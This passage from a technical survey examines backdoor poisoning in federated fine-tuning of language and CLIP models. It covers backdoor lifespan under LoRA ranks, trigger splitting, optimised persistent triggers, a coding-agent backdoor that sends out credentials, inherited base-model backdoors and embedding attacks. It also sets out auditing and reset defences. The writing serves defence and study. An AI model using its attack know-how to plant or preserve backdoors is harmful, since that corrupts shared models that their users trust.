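Vuillod and colleagues hypothesize that the reversal depends on how far the model moves in ordinary training. They measured how much the parameters changed over every 50 rounds. After round 500, the changes were about fifty times smaller at rank 2 than under full fine-tuning, and the success rate dropped faster where the changes were larger. A plot of the model's internal representations is consistent with this hypothesis. At the end of the attack, triggered images sat close to the target class in both versions. A thousand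 rounds later they still did at rank 2, but under full fine-tuning they had returned to their true classes. This evidence is correlational and comes from only a few settings.

A toy model makes the argument easier to follow. It is an illustration with invented numbers and isn't fitted to any experiment. Let s be the strength of the backdoor in the shared model, from 0 to 1, and let it change each round by

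s_next = s + f·a·(1 − s) − (1 − f)·c·s

Here f is the malicious share of clients in a round, a is how strongly malicious training pushes the backdoor's strength towards 1, and c is the fraction of that strength that honest training erases. In this example, f is 0.2 during the attack window and 0 afterwards. Full fine-tuning has a = 0.5 and c = 0.02. The low-rank adapter is five times slower both to gain the backdoor and to lose it, with a = 0.1 and c = 0.004. In the first round, the strength rises from 0 to 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 with full fine-tuning and to 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 with the adapter.

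| | Full fine-tuning | Low rank |
|---|---|---|
| Strength after a 30-round window | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| Rounds above 0.4 after that window | 36 | 21 |
| Strength after a 200-round window | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Rounds above 0.4 after that window | 38 | 189 |

After the short window, the adapter's backdoor is barely above the threshold, so it soon falls below it even though it fades slowly. After the long window, both backdoors are almost equally strong, so the one that fades more slowly lasts longer. With these numbers, the adapter's backdoor outlasts the other if the window is at least 34 rounds. Raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.5 would reduce the lifespan of the adapter's backdoor after the short window to zero.

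The toy model gives full fine-tuning only two extra rounds of lifespan for the longer window, but the real lifespan more than tripled between windows of 40 and 100 rounds. A plausible reason is that further poisoned training keeps widening the margin by which the fine-tuned model prefers the target label, even after nearly every triggered image gets that label and the success rate stops rising, so honest training has more to undo.

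Like adapter rank, the server learning rate can slow both the learning and the forgetting of a backdoor. This rate is the factor by which the server multiplies the averaged update before applying it. Dao and colleagues varied it and found that at a low value of 0.1 the backdoor developed slowly and lasted longer, while at high values it appeared and disappeared quickly. They recommend a middle range of 0.4 to 0.6. An auditor who compares adapter ranks has to hold the server learning rate fixed, or its effect may be mistaken for an effect of rank.

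### The window changes which attack looks worst

Vuillod and colleagues tested the plain attack and three published ones. Neurotoxin avoids the parameters that ordinary training changes most, so that later updates from honest clients are less likely to overwrite the backdoor. The distributed backdoor attack (DBA) gives each malicious client only a piece of the trigger. A3FL keeps adjusting the trigger to the current shared model.

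With full fine-tuning and a 30-round window, A3FL lasted longest, and Neurotoxin and DBA did slightly better than the plain attack after round 100. The ranking changed with a 200-round window, which gave DBA, whose clients each use a quarter of the trigger, enough time to do well. Vuillod and colleagues concluded that A3FL had led because it takes hold quickly, not because its backdoor is inherently harder to forget. With rank-2 adapters, both DBA and Neurotoxin had shorter lifespans than the plain attack. A benchmark that compares lifespans after one short window therefore partly measures how quickly attacks take hold.

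In other tests of the same attacks, the results also depended on how clients took part. Dao and colleagues found that DBA peaked at 46 per cent success on CIFAR-10 when the server drew clients at random, so its lifespan at a 50 per cent threshold was zero. When they made the malicious clients take part together, as in the original DBA experiments, the attack was stronger and lasted longer. Neurotoxin's durability depended on whether the malicious clients trained on the same data. With different data, they avoided different sets of parameters, and honest training could more easily overwrite the backdoor.

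Lian and colleagues found a more basic problem with the claim that splitting a trigger makes a backdoor last. Studies usually compare several clients that each hold part of the trigger with one client that holds all of it, so the split attack also sends more poisoned updates. None of the nineteen studies compared a split trigger with a complete one used by the same number of attackers. Lian and colleagues ran that comparison in 875 federated runs on image tasks, most of them with four malicious clients among 100.

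Adding attackers raised the success rate in every run, by 7.5 to 83.4 points on average depending on the setting. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed it by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when both versions had the same tuning. In a reproduction of the original DBA test, four attackers injected one after another, and honest training followed. After 100 clean rounds, four attackers with pieces of the trigger kept a success rate 8.5 points higher than one attacker who injected once, and four attackers with the complete trigger kept one 22.8 points higher. A single attacker who injected four times came within 6.1 points of the four attackers, so most of the persistence that earlier work had credited to splitting came from the number of poisoned updates.

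Splitting the trigger did help on CIFAR-10 when the pieces sat in the four corners of the image. After 100 clean rounds, the split trigger was 16.6 points ahead of the complete one, although it had trailed by 9.6 points when the pieces sat close together. No one has run the same comparison on the words of a text trigger. In models trained on the pieces, the best single piece reached a median of 86 per cent of the full trigger's success rate, compared with 19 per cent in models trained on the complete trigger. An auditor who tracks the decay of a multi-part trigger should therefore also test each part, because the full trigger's success rate does not show how well the parts still work.

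### Resetting part of the adapter

Vuillod and colleagues also tried a remedy for the long backdoor lifespans at low rank. Every five rounds they reset 1 per cent of the entries of A and B to their starting values, which makes the model relearn a small part of the ordinary task from honest data. At rank 2 with the 200-round window, the plain backdoor had lasted to the end of the run. With the resets it faded within a few hundred rounds, and clean accuracy changed by less than 0.5 per cent. The resets had the same effect on the other three attacks.

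A rough calculation shows why this takes hundreds of rounds. Each contribution to the product BA multiplies one entry of B by one entry of A, so it loses a trained value if either entry is reset to its initial value. If the resets pick entries at random, each one affects about 2 per cent of the contributions, and half of them have lost a trained value after about 35 resets, or some 170 rounds. A project of only 30 rounds would have six resets, which would reach about 11 per cent. The published schedule would do little in a project that short, and a faster one might reduce accuracy more than Vuillod and colleagues measured.

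Vuillod and colleagues also used an unusual initialisation for their adapters, PiSSA, which builds A and B from the largest components of the pretrained matrix, so a reset restores part of the original model. With the standard initialisation, B starts at zero, so a reset entry of B contributes nothing until training changes it again. They saw no difference between the two initialisations that would alter their conclusions about rank, but anyone using resets with standard LoRA should measure the accuracy loss again.

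Resets shorten the backdoor's lifespan but do not stop malicious clients from planting it. The server can apply resets to the shared adapter after averaging, without seeing individual updates, so they are compatible with secure aggregation.

### Whether this holds for language models

Vuillod and colleagues tested only images, and they call the transfer of their findings to language tasks an open question. No replication on federated language models appears to have been published by early December 2026. Several differences between the settings could matter. The 81,400 trainable values at rank 2 match 73,728 adapter values plus a complete ten-class output layer, which suggests that the output layer was trained in full at every rank. A language model fine-tuned with LoRA normally keeps its output layer frozen. Language projects also tend to run for tens of rounds rather than 1,500. The backdoor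 may also take hold much sooner in language models, as it did in the runs of Dogani and colleagues.

*When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) describes attacks by a malicious server on federated question-answering models. Planting a backdoor was noticeably harder at rank 512 than at rank 1,024 or with full fine-tuning, and training converged more slowly. This is consistent with the image results, but the ranks are far above the usual 4 to 32, and the result concerns how quickly a backdoor takes hold, not how long it lasts.

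More is known about how long backdoors last when one organisation fine-tunes a language model that someone else has backdoored. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested coding agents that sent a credentials file to an attacker whenever a certain comment appeared in the code. After 3,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoor's success rate had fallen from 100 per cent to 8 per cent in a model with 3 billion parameters, 20 per cent with 7 billion and 7 per cent with 30 billion. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks then left the rates at 7, 20 and 8 per cent. The agents never sent the file in 100 tests without the trigger, so even the lowest rate reflects a real backdoor. When the researchers prepared the 7-billion model in advance so that its backdoor would withstand later training, it still succeeded 74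 per cent of the time after fine-tuning and 76 per cent after reinforcement learning.

They link survival to two properties of the model before clean training begins. One is the strength of the backdoor, measured by the probability that the model gives to the target answer. The other is how much ordinary training pushes the model in the same direction as the backdoor. In the toy model above, a strong backdoor corresponds to a high s at the end of the window, and a strong push in the same direction corresponds to a small c.

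*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that how long a backdoor lasts can depend heavily on its trigger. The researchers planted backdoors in three small language models through a sentiment task, then trained the models on clean examples of the same task. With a trigger of rare tokens, the attack's success rate fell from 100 to 70 per cent in the model with 0.5 billion parameters, from 87 to 4 per cent in the 1-billion model, and from 46 to 0 per cent in the 1.5-billion model. The backdoor in the largest model had never taken hold properly, so its loss is weak evidence that larger models forget faster. With triggers optimised to agree with clean training, the success rate stayed at 100 per cent in all three models, and was still 99 or 100 per cent after further training on code and mathematics.

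Cui and colleagues found that the choice of clean data also mattered. When they later trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on code and mathematics without any sentiment examples, the optimised trigger's success rate fell to 67 per cent. It stayed at 100 per cent when they included clean sentiment examples, a common way to stop a model from losing an earlier skill. A federated project is closer to the case with sentiment examples, because it trains on its own task in every round. Ordinary rounds might therefore weaken a plain trigger but preserve an optimised one. Cui and colleagues updated the full model or froze parts of it and did not use LoRA, so their results don't show how rank affects a backdoor's durability.

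Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, found that clean LoRA training removes backdoors in pretrained weights less well than full fine-tuning does. They attribute this more to weak and poorly aligned updates than to low rank itself. Federated fine-tuning is a separate case because a malicious client plants its backdoor in the adapter, which honest clients keep changing. The closest federated result for language models is the five-round attack by Li and colleagues, whose effect lasted after the attackers left, but that attack had no trigger.

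### Measuring the lifespan in a project

The auditor extends the two runs from the previous section, one clean and one with a harmless planted backdoor, by adding clean rounds after the poisoned clients stop. Two attack lengths are worth testing. The first should match the attack the project expects, such as one organisation misbehaving for ten rounds before someone notices. The second should be long enough for the backdoor's success rate to level off, because a backdoor the model has only partly learned can make any setting look safe. If the budget allows only one, the longer attack gives the more cautious estimate.

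Each report should include the full curve of attack success rates, the backdoor's lifespan at two or more thresholds, and the number of malicious updates that entered the average. Every threshold should be above the success rate measured in a clean run, where there is no backdoor. Runs that compare ranks or learning rates should sample clients in the same order. If the success rate is still above a threshold when the run ends, the lifespan at that threshold should be reported as a minimum.

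The auditor should also record the average probability that the model gives to the target answer on triggered inputs, since this keeps changing after the success rate reaches 100 per cent. Suppose two adapters both give the target answer to every triggered prompt, one with a probability of 0.6 and the other with 0.999. Their success rates are the same, but training by honest clients has to lower the second adapter's probability much further before its answer changes. For an answer of several tokens, the auditor should record the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities.

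If a backdoor's measured lifespan is longer than the number of training rounds left, excluding the malicious client will not clean the model in time. The server can instead restore the shared adapter from before that client joined and repeat the later rounds without the client. This requires keeping the adapter from every round, but LoRA adapters are small. At 34 megabytes each, the size worked out earlier for Llama 2 at rank 32, a hundred rounds take up 3.4 gigabytes.

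## Whether adapters are easier to backdoor than full fine-tuning

Published results seem to conflict on whether adapters are easier to backdoor than full fine-tuning. *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gan and colleagues, 2024) concludes that parameter-efficient methods are more susceptible to backdoors. *Breaking PEFT Limitations* (Zhao, Gan and colleagues, 2024), from much the same group, reports that ordinary backdoor attacks on adapters often fail where the same attacks on a fully fine-tuned model succeed almost every time.

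The two results are compatible because the papers tested different things. *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks* measured whether clean training removed a backdoor already in the pretrained weights. *Breaking PEFT Limitations* started with clean weights and tried to plant a backdoor by training the adapter on poisoned data. Federated training adds a third case, covered by the lifespan experiments in the previous section, in which honest clients keep training a shared adapter that contains a backdoor.

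### The argument that a low rank leaves less room for a trigger

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, give a mathematical reason to expect that planting is harder through LoRA. Their argument starts from a measure of how much training on one example affects the model's output on another. Let F(x; θ) be the output for input x with parameters θ. A small training step on example x′ changes the output for x in proportion to

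K(x, x′) = ∇F(x; θ)ᵀ ∇F(x′; θ)

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters. This product of two gradients is the neural tangent kernel. When it is zero, training on x′ leaves the output for x alone. Liang and colleagues use the kernel between a clean example and its poisoned version to measure how far the poison moves training. They also rely on a known result that the kernel of an extremely wide network stays constant during training, so that one calculation at the start describes the whole run.

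Now suppose that only one layer differs between the two methods. Let h be the vector of n numbers that enters this layer for input x, and h′ the vector for x′. In full fine-tuning, the gradient of one of the layer's outputs with respect to its weights is h itself, so the layer adds hᵀh′ to the kernel. In LoRA, B starts at zero, which makes the gradient with respect to A zero as well. The gradient with respect to B is Ah, so the layer adds (Ah)ᵀ(Ah′), which equals hᵀAᵀAh′. The difference between the two methods is therefore

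K_LoRA − K_full = hᵀ(AᵀA − I)h′

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged.

The eigenvalues of AᵀA − I measure how much LoRA loses in each direction. A has only r rows, so AᵀA has at most r nonzero eigenvalues. If the entries of A have variance σ² and n is much larger than r, each of these is close to nσ². AᵀA − I therefore has r eigenvalues near nσ² − 1 and n − r equal to −1.

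The theorem in the paper gives different values, nσ² and 0, but these are the eigenvalues of AᵀA, as its proof shows. They can't be the eigenvalues of AᵀA − I, because nσ² is positive and the theorem correctly states that AᵀA − I has no positive eigenvalue. The conclusion still holds after the correction as long as σ² is below 1/n. LoRA's standard starting values have a variance of 1/(3n), which gives r eigenvalues of about −2/3 and n − r of −1. In a layer of width 1,024 with a rank of 8, eight directions keep about a third of their influence in full fine-tuning, and the other 1,016 keep none.

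A second, more serious problem is that the derivation leaves out LoRA's scaling constant α/r. Liang and colleagues used α = 16 and r = 8 in their tests, so their adapters multiplied BA by 2. That doubles the gradient with respect to B and quadruples the layer's contribution to the kernel. The eight eigenvalues then become 4/3 − 1 = 1/3, so a training step moves the LoRA model further in those directions than the fully fine-tuned one. The claim that LoRA is less sensitive in every direction is therefore false at the paper's own settings. LoRA still starts out unable to move the model in almost all directions, which is enough to support the rest of the argument.

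Liang and colleagues reason that a backdoor attacker needs poisoned examples to teach the model the trigger without disturbing its ordinary behaviour, so the gradient of a triggered example should be nearly at right angles to the gradient of its clean twin. There are fewer ways to achieve this when fewer directions are open to the update. For example, a layer might have three inputs, with a clean example h = (1, 1, 0) and a triggered version h′ = (1, 1, 2). Full fine-tuning can learn to respond to the third number. If a rank-1 adapter starts with A = (1, 0, 0), then Ah and Ah′ both equal 1, and no value of B can make the adapter treat the two examples differently.

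By contrast, an attacker who flips labels at random to ruin a model's accuracy wants the bad examples to interfere with the good ones as much as possible, so their gradients should point along the same lines. Liang and colleagues expect LoRA to do worse than full fine-tuning against this kind of poisoning, because LoRA restricts updates to a few directions, which makes interference hard to avoid.

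The argument has two weak points. First, it includes the premise that a backdoor attacker wants a small kernel between a clean example and its triggered twin, so LoRA's smaller kernel isn't in itself a sign of resistance. Second, the directions are closed only at the start of training. After one step B is no longer zero, so A receives a gradient that includes the trigger's direction and can turn towards it. In a federated project the shared B is nonzero from the second round onwards. The assumption of a constant kernel rules out this movement, but Liang and colleagues acknowledge that real weights change during fine-tuning.

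### Planting a backdoor in practice

Liang and colleagues tested the argument on BERT-large using six language tasks with two possible answers each, such as judging the sentiment of a film review. They appended a short string of punctuation to some of the training texts, changed the labels of those texts to the target, and ran every experiment with five random seeds. On triggered inputs, models trained with rank-8 adapters scored up to 30 per cent better than fully fine-tuned ones. The gap was largest on tasks such as film reviews and matching questions, and almost disappeared on a test of grammatical acceptability. Both methods performed the same on inputs without the trigger.

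They also tried four other attacks and reported accuracy, precision and recall on triggered inputs. These three figures determine the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs from the other class that the model assigned to the target label. The calculated rates, in per cent, are as follows.

| Attack | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Several trigger words | 33 | 19 |
| Rewritten style | 49 | 27 |
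| Trigger in the instruction | 99 | 95 |
| Trigger only in correctly labelled examples | 12 | 11 |

LoRA resisted the attacks better than full fine-tuning in every row, but the margin was useful in only two. The attack through the instruction worked against both methods. The last attack hardly worked on either, since LoRA models trained on clean data already gave the target label to about 8 per cent of such inputs.

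Resistance to backdoors weakened as the rank rose from 4 to 512, while resistance to label noise strengthened. On film reviews, accuracy dropped sharply at ranks below 16. Liang and colleagues therefore advise using the lowest rank that still performs well enough if backdoors are the main concern, and initializing A with a small variance.

Their comparison does not isolate the effect of rank. The low-rank adapters trained with a learning rate of 0.00003, ten times the rate used for high-rank adapters and full fine-tuning. The larger steps should have helped the low-rank adapters learn the trigger, so they probably didn't create LoRA's advantage. But the same learning rate affects the two methods differently, and without a common measure of progress on the ordinary task, we can't tell a structural effect from a difference in training speed. All the training was also centralised, with one party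 using a mixture of clean and poisoned data and no averaging to dilute the result.

The gap was much smaller in a newer generative model. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on general instructions, with 2 per cent of the examples poisoned so that a trigger would make the model comply with harmful requests. Three attacks succeeded 91, 93 and 87 per cent of the time under full fine-tuning and 85, 89 and 85 per cent under LoRA. These rates are consistent with a test of 99 prompts. If so, the largest difference, 6 points, has a standard error of between 4 and 5 points. The comparison also lacks compliance rates without the trigger, and earlier results on harmful requests showed that a general loss of refusals can account for much of such a score.

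*Breaking PEFT Limitations* reports far larger gaps. The researchers trained the language model OPT-1.3B on film reviews, using either a rank-8 LoRA adapter or full fine-tuning. They used clean-label attacks, in which the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already carry the target label. With full fine-tuning, the attack success rate was at least 99 per cent for all four triggers. With LoRA, it was 16 per cent for a nonsense token, 38 per cent for a particular prompt wording, 78 per cent for a fixed sentence and 81 per cent for a sentence structure. The LoRA models were slightly more accurate on clean reviews than the fully fine-tuned ones.

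Zhao and colleagues explain this with the information bottleneck, the idea that training tends to discard input features that don't help predict the label. In a clean-label attack the review already predicts the label, so the model doesn't need the trigger, and an adapter with few trainable values has little spare capacity to learn it. If this is right, the gap should be smaller when the attacker also changes the labels, because then only the trigger predicts the wrong label. In that test, attack success with LoRA was 61 per cent on film reviews, 89 per cent on product reviews and 78 per cent on news topics, against 99 or 100 per cent with full fine-tuning. A gap remained on all three datasets, but it was less than half as wide as in the clean-label attack that used a nonsense token.

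Adding more poisoned examples raised LoRA's success rate only partway to that of full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning needed about 250 poisoned examples, out of some 6,900, for a success rate near 100 per cent with the nonsense token, while LoRA reached 55 per cent with 1,500. Increasing the rank helped more. Raising the trainable share of the model from 0.12 to 3.68 per cent, a rank of roughly 250, increased the success rate from 16 to 75 per cent.

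Adapters learned backdoors slowly in these experiments, but the researchers also showed that an adapter can hold one. They used a small, fully fine-tuned model that already contained the backdoor to guide the training of the larger model's adapter. With the adapter still at rank 8, the nonsense token's average success rate on film reviews rose from 36 to 94 per cent across four models of up to 8 billion parameters. A low rank therefore offers most protection against an attacker who can only poison data, because a malicious client that controls its own training has other ways to get a backdoor into the adapter.

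The learning rate also matters. The paper gives a single rate of 0.00002, which is low for LoRA. Dogani and colleagues' federated attack on Llama-2-7B, which was far more successful, also used rank 8 but a learning rate ten times as high.

The only comparison of adapter ranks on federated language models is in *When the Aggregator Cheats*, where the attacker is the server. Four clients trained a question-answering model together, and after the last round the server fine-tuned it once more to add a backdoor. The backdoor made the model recommend a particular business when a question contained a trigger phrase. The success rates, in per cent, were as follows.

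| Model and data | Full fine-tuning | Rank 1,024 | Rank 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical | 95 | 93 | 75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mental health | 100 | 93 | 72 |
| Qwen3-8B, medical | 100 | 100 | 92 |
| Qwen3-8B, mental health | 75 | 92 | 95 |

Planting the backdoor was harder in Llama at rank 512, but in the last row the lowest rank gave the highest attack success rate. On the medical data, the rank-512 Llama model also answered ordinary questions worse before any poisoning, scoring 5.9 out of 10 against 7.5 at rank 1,024. Some of the drop in attack success there may have happened because the adapter trained poorly in general. That doesn't explain the drop on the mental-health data, where the clean scores were almost equal.

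The researchers left out the usual small ranks because they found adapters of rank 256 and below hard to train in their federated set-up. The server planted the backdoor after the last round, so no honest client diluted it. The results therefore measure how well an adapter absorbs a backdoor, not whether one client in ten can plant it.

### A backdoor that came with the base model

Most projects start from a model that someone else trained. If that model already contains a backdoor, the project can inherit it even when every client is honest.

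In a study of poisoned weights, Zhao and colleagues planted backdoors in BERT, RoBERTa and LLaMA by training them on poisoned data from a related task. They then fine-tuned each model on clean film reviews, as an unsuspecting user would. When the trigger was a fixed sentence, the backdoor in LLaMA succeeded 100 per cent of the time after LoRA training and 14 per cent after full fine-tuning. The rates were 100 and 34 per cent when the trigger was a nonsense token, and 71 and 47 per cent when it was a sentence structure. The LoRA model with the sentence trigger labelled 96 per cent of clean reviews correctly, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

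Full fine-tuning isn't a dependable remedy. When the attacker had poisoned the model with the same dataset that the user later trained on, the sentence trigger in LLaMA survived full fine-tuning at 99.7 per cent. Luong and Chen compared both methods over three models, three datasets and two triggers. After full fine-tuning the backdoor's success rate was still above 90 per cent in 8 of the 18 combinations, including all six on the test of grammatical acceptability. After LoRA training it was never below 84 per cent. (Their film-review figures for the two methods match those of Zhao and colleagues to the second decimal, so on that dataset the two papers amount to one set of runs.)

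Luong and Chen explain the difference by comparing two forces on a triggered input. The poisoned weights push the model towards the attacker's label, and the LoRA update pushes it towards the correct one. Write σ_pre for the largest singular value of the pretrained matrix, which is the most it can stretch any input, and σ_Δ for that of the LoRA product BA. The scaling factor s is α/r. For a linear classifier, the correct label wins when

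s > (ρ_bd / (ρ_cl − ρ_tr)) · (σ_pre / σ_Δ)

Each ρ is a fraction of the largest possible push. ρ_bd is the backdoor's push towards the attacker's label, and ρ_cl is the update's push towards the correct label on clean inputs. ρ_tr limits how much the trigger can change the update's push, and the formula applies only if ρ_cl is larger than ρ_tr. As an invented example, suppose σ_pre is 20, σ_Δ is 0.5, ρ_bd is 0.5, ρ_cl is 0.3 and ρ_tr is 0.1. The scaling factor must then exceed (0.5/0.2) × (20/0.5) = 100, while a typical setting such as α = 16 with r = 8 gives 2.

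(As printed, the paper's assumption sets ρ_bd as a lower limit on the backdoor's push, while the result needs an upper limit. Setting ρ_bd to 1, its largest possible value, makes the formula safe in every case.)

Luong and Chen don't treat rank as the main cause because it does not appear in the formula. In BERT and RoBERTa, they found that the singular values of the LoRA updates were far smaller than those of the pretrained weights in every layer. When they multiplied a finished LoRA update in LLaMA by increasingly large factors, the backdoor stayed near its maximum and then collapsed, as the formula predicts. At a factor of 128, however, accuracy on clean inputs also fell.

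Their explanation for the weak updates is less convincing. They point out that a poisoned model often does well on the new task before any fine-tuning, so the adapter has little to correct. Before fine-tuning, BERT scored 76 per cent on film reviews and RoBERTa 81, but LLaMA scored 51, no better than guessing. LLaMA's adapter had almost the whole task to learn, and the backdoor still survived at 100 per cent.

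Luong and Chen also propose a modified training method, RoRA, which strengthens the update and steers it away from the main directions of the pretrained weights. In LLaMA trained on film reviews, RoRA lowered the success rate of the nonsense token from 100 to 2 per cent, and it added at most 17 per cent to the training time. On the grammar task, the sentence trigger still worked 60 per cent of the time in BERT and 75 per cent in RoBERTa. RoRA is risky in a federated project because its last step enlarges the finished update until it matches the pretrained weights in strength, which would also enlarge anything a malicious client had put into the shared adapter.

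Zhao and colleagues use the backdoor's persistence to detect triggered inputs. They train extra parameter-efficient weights on the poisoned model, using clean examples with random labels. The resulting module makes low-confidence predictions on ordinary inputs but still makes high-confidence predictions on triggered ones, because the random labels don't break the link between trigger and target. Rejecting inputs with very high-confidence predictions cut the success rate of the sentence trigger in the LoRA-tuned LLaMA from 100 per cent to zero. For the sentence-structure trigger, the rate fell only from 71 to 29 per cent.

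An auditor using the measurement procedure described earlier can easily miss a backdoor inherited from the base model. The clean and attacked runs both start from that model, so the backdoor is present in both, and subtracting one result from the other cancels its effect. Excluding a client or restoring an earlier adapter doesn't remove the backdoor, because neither changes the base weights. Before the first round, a project should check where its base model came from and record which exact version every client uses.

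### The attack that frozen embeddings prevent

LoRA does prevent one attack that full fine-tuning allows, which is changing the model's embedding table, where each row is the vector for one token. Yoo and Kwak showed in 2022 that a malicious client in federated text classification can plant a backdoor by changing only the rows of a few rare words and using those words as triggers. The attack needed fewer than 1 per cent of the clients to be malicious.

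The attack works because a row changes only when its word occurs in the training data. Honest clients whose data doesn't contain the rare word return its row unchanged. In the simplified calculation from the section on averaging, one attacker among ten clients moves the row a tenth of the remaining distance to the attacker's target each round. Once the attacker leaves, the row stays the same apart from any weight decay (a routine shrinking of parameters during training), so the backdoor can otherwise weaken only through changes in the rest of the model.

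LoRA normally leaves the embedding table frozen, so a client that can send only A and B cannot change the table's rows. Rare words can still serve as triggers, as the nonsense token in the *ProtegoFed* tests did, because each already has its own vector in the frozen table and the adapter can learn to react to it. But every client trains the same A and B in every round, so the attacker has no parameters that it alone updates.

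Some projects unfreeze the embedding table without thinking of it as a security decision, for instance when they add tokens to mark the parts of a conversation. The server should check each update against the list of trainable parameters and reject any that contains others. A project that needs new tokens can train only their rows and keep the rest of the table fixed.

### Choosing a rank

The evidence points in different directions depending on where the backdoor sits.

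| Question | Evidence | Setting | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planting through the adapter | Liang and colleagues | One trainer; BERT-large, Llama-3.2-3B | Harder with LoRA, especially at low rank; small gap on Llama |
| Planting through the adapter | *Breaking PEFT Limitations* | One trainer; OPT-1.3B | Much harder with LoRA; easier as rank rises |
| Planting through the adapter | *When the Aggregator Cheats* | Federated, malicious server; Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B | Harder at rank 512 on Llama; mixed on Qwen |
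| Planting through rare-word embeddings | Yoo and Kwak | Federated; text classifiers | Impossible while the embeddings stay frozen |
| Keeping a backdoor in the base weights | Zhao and colleagues; Luong and Chen | One trainer; BERT, RoBERTa, LLaMA | LoRA keeps it more often |
| Keeping a backdoor in the shared adapter | Vuillod and colleagues | Federated; image models | After a long attack, it lasts longest at the lowest rank |

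A project that expects a short attack by someone who can only poison data has some reason to prefer a low rank. That reason weakens as the attack gets longer, because an adapter that learns a backdoor slowly also loses it slowly. A low rank is weak protection against an attacker who controls local training, even in a short project. These results don't justify giving up accuracy on the real task for a lower rank, and the base model needs the same scrutiny at any rank.

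If two or three ranks perform equally well, the project can use the harmless planted backdoor from the earlier procedure to compare them. The comparison is fair only if each rank gets a learning rate that brings it to the same clean accuracy in about the same number of rounds. Otherwise the test mostly measures how fast each rank learns. Many projects also leave α fixed when they change the rank, which changes the scaling factor α/r and therefore how strongly the adapter acts on the model. With α at 16, the factor is 4 at rank 4 and 0.25 at rank 64. Setting α in proportion to the rank keeps the factor constant.

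## Backdoors through soft prompts and other small updates

A federated client that trains a soft prompt sends even less data than one that trains LoRA factors. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, a prompt of 20 vectors holds 20 × 4,096 = 81,920 values, about 1/200 as many as the rank-32 adapter counted earlier. The vectors are the same for every input, so they can steer what the frozen model computes but can't add anything inside it that recognises a backdoor trigger. Averaging also dilutes a malicious client's changes to the vectors, as it does with LoRA factors.

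### The early result on language models

The first federated test supported this view. In *FedPrompt* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2022), ten clients tuned 20-vector prompts for BERT, RoBERTa and T5 on eight classification datasets. For BERT, each client sent about 16,000 values per round, or 0.014 per cent of the 109.5 million sent in full fine-tuning. Accuracy on film reviews was about one point lower than with full fine-tuning.

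The researchers then made one of the ten clients malicious, poisoned all of its training data with a trigger word, and ran 20 rounds for each of 48 combinations of dataset, model and data split. Compared with a clean run, the attack changed the rate of target answers on triggered inputs by between −5.3 and +5.8 points, and raised it by about 1 point on average. The clearest sign of the attack was on a spam dataset where clean models almost never gave the target answer. The rate there rose to between 4 and 6 per cent in all six combinations.

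The prompt did have enough capacity to hold the backdoor. On film reviews with BERT, the malicious client's own copy gave the target answer to every triggered input after one round of local training, while the shared model gave it about as often as it would without an attack. *PPT* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) also showed, outside federated training, that a poisoned prompt alone can tie a trigger word to a target label in a frozen language model.

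Zhao and colleagues think that averaging cancelled the backdoor, but dilution alone can't explain that. In the simplified calculation from the section on averaging, one attacker in ten reaches a strength of 0.88 after 20 rounds. Honest clients were probably erasing much of the backdoor in each round, since each takes up to 1,000 training steps on so few shared values. The test used a single attacker and an ordinary trigger, and the researchers warned that specialised attacks might still succeed.

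### Three attacks on CLIP

The attacks that later succeeded were on CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and both produce vectors of the same length. To classify a photo, CLIP compares the image's vector with the vector of one caption per class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the class whose caption is closest. Federated prompt tuning usually freezes both encoders and replaces the words "a photo of a" with trainable vectors, the prompt P.

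Write f(x) for the vector of image x and g(P, c) for the vector of the caption for class c. A triggered image x* ends up in the attacker's target class t when

cos(f(x*), g(P, t)) > cos(f(x*), g(P, c)) for every other class c

where cos is the cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two vectors point in the same direction.

Three groups attacked this kind of project. The table gives their results with plain averaging and no defence.

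| | Khan and colleagues, June 2025 | Zhang and colleagues, August 2025 | Zhai and colleagues, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/16 |
| Malicious clients | 25% | varied from 10 to 40% | 1 of 20 |
| Trigger | faint noise | faint noise | patch of 32 × 32 pixels |
| Attack success rate | 16–94% over five datasets | 63–97% over eight datasets | 98% on average |
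| Change in clean accuracy | −3.0 to +0.5 points | −1.6 to +1.0 points | −2.2 points on average, against a rival attack |

The success rate of the attack in *SABRE-FL* (Khan, Chandio and Anwar, 2025) depended heavily on the dataset. With eight labelled images per class on each client, it was 94 per cent on aircraft models, 42 on flowers, 35 on textures, 21 on food and 16 on pets. With 16 images per class, the rate on food rose above 85 per cent, so giving the prompt more training data may also make the backdoor easier to learn.

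*BadPromptFL* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) had the malicious clients agree on one trigger, which changed no pixel by more than 8 of 255 brightness levels. The attack's success rate was already high after 10 to 20 of the 100 rounds. In most of the tests that varied the share of malicious clients, it came close to 100 per cent once that share passed 20 per cent. The range in the table is for evenly spread data. With uneven data the rates ran from 32 to more than 99 per cent, but the clean-accuracy baselines for those runs are unreliable. One of them lists the same score, 64.53, for flowers and textures, and against that baseline the attacked model appears to gain 27 points on flowers.

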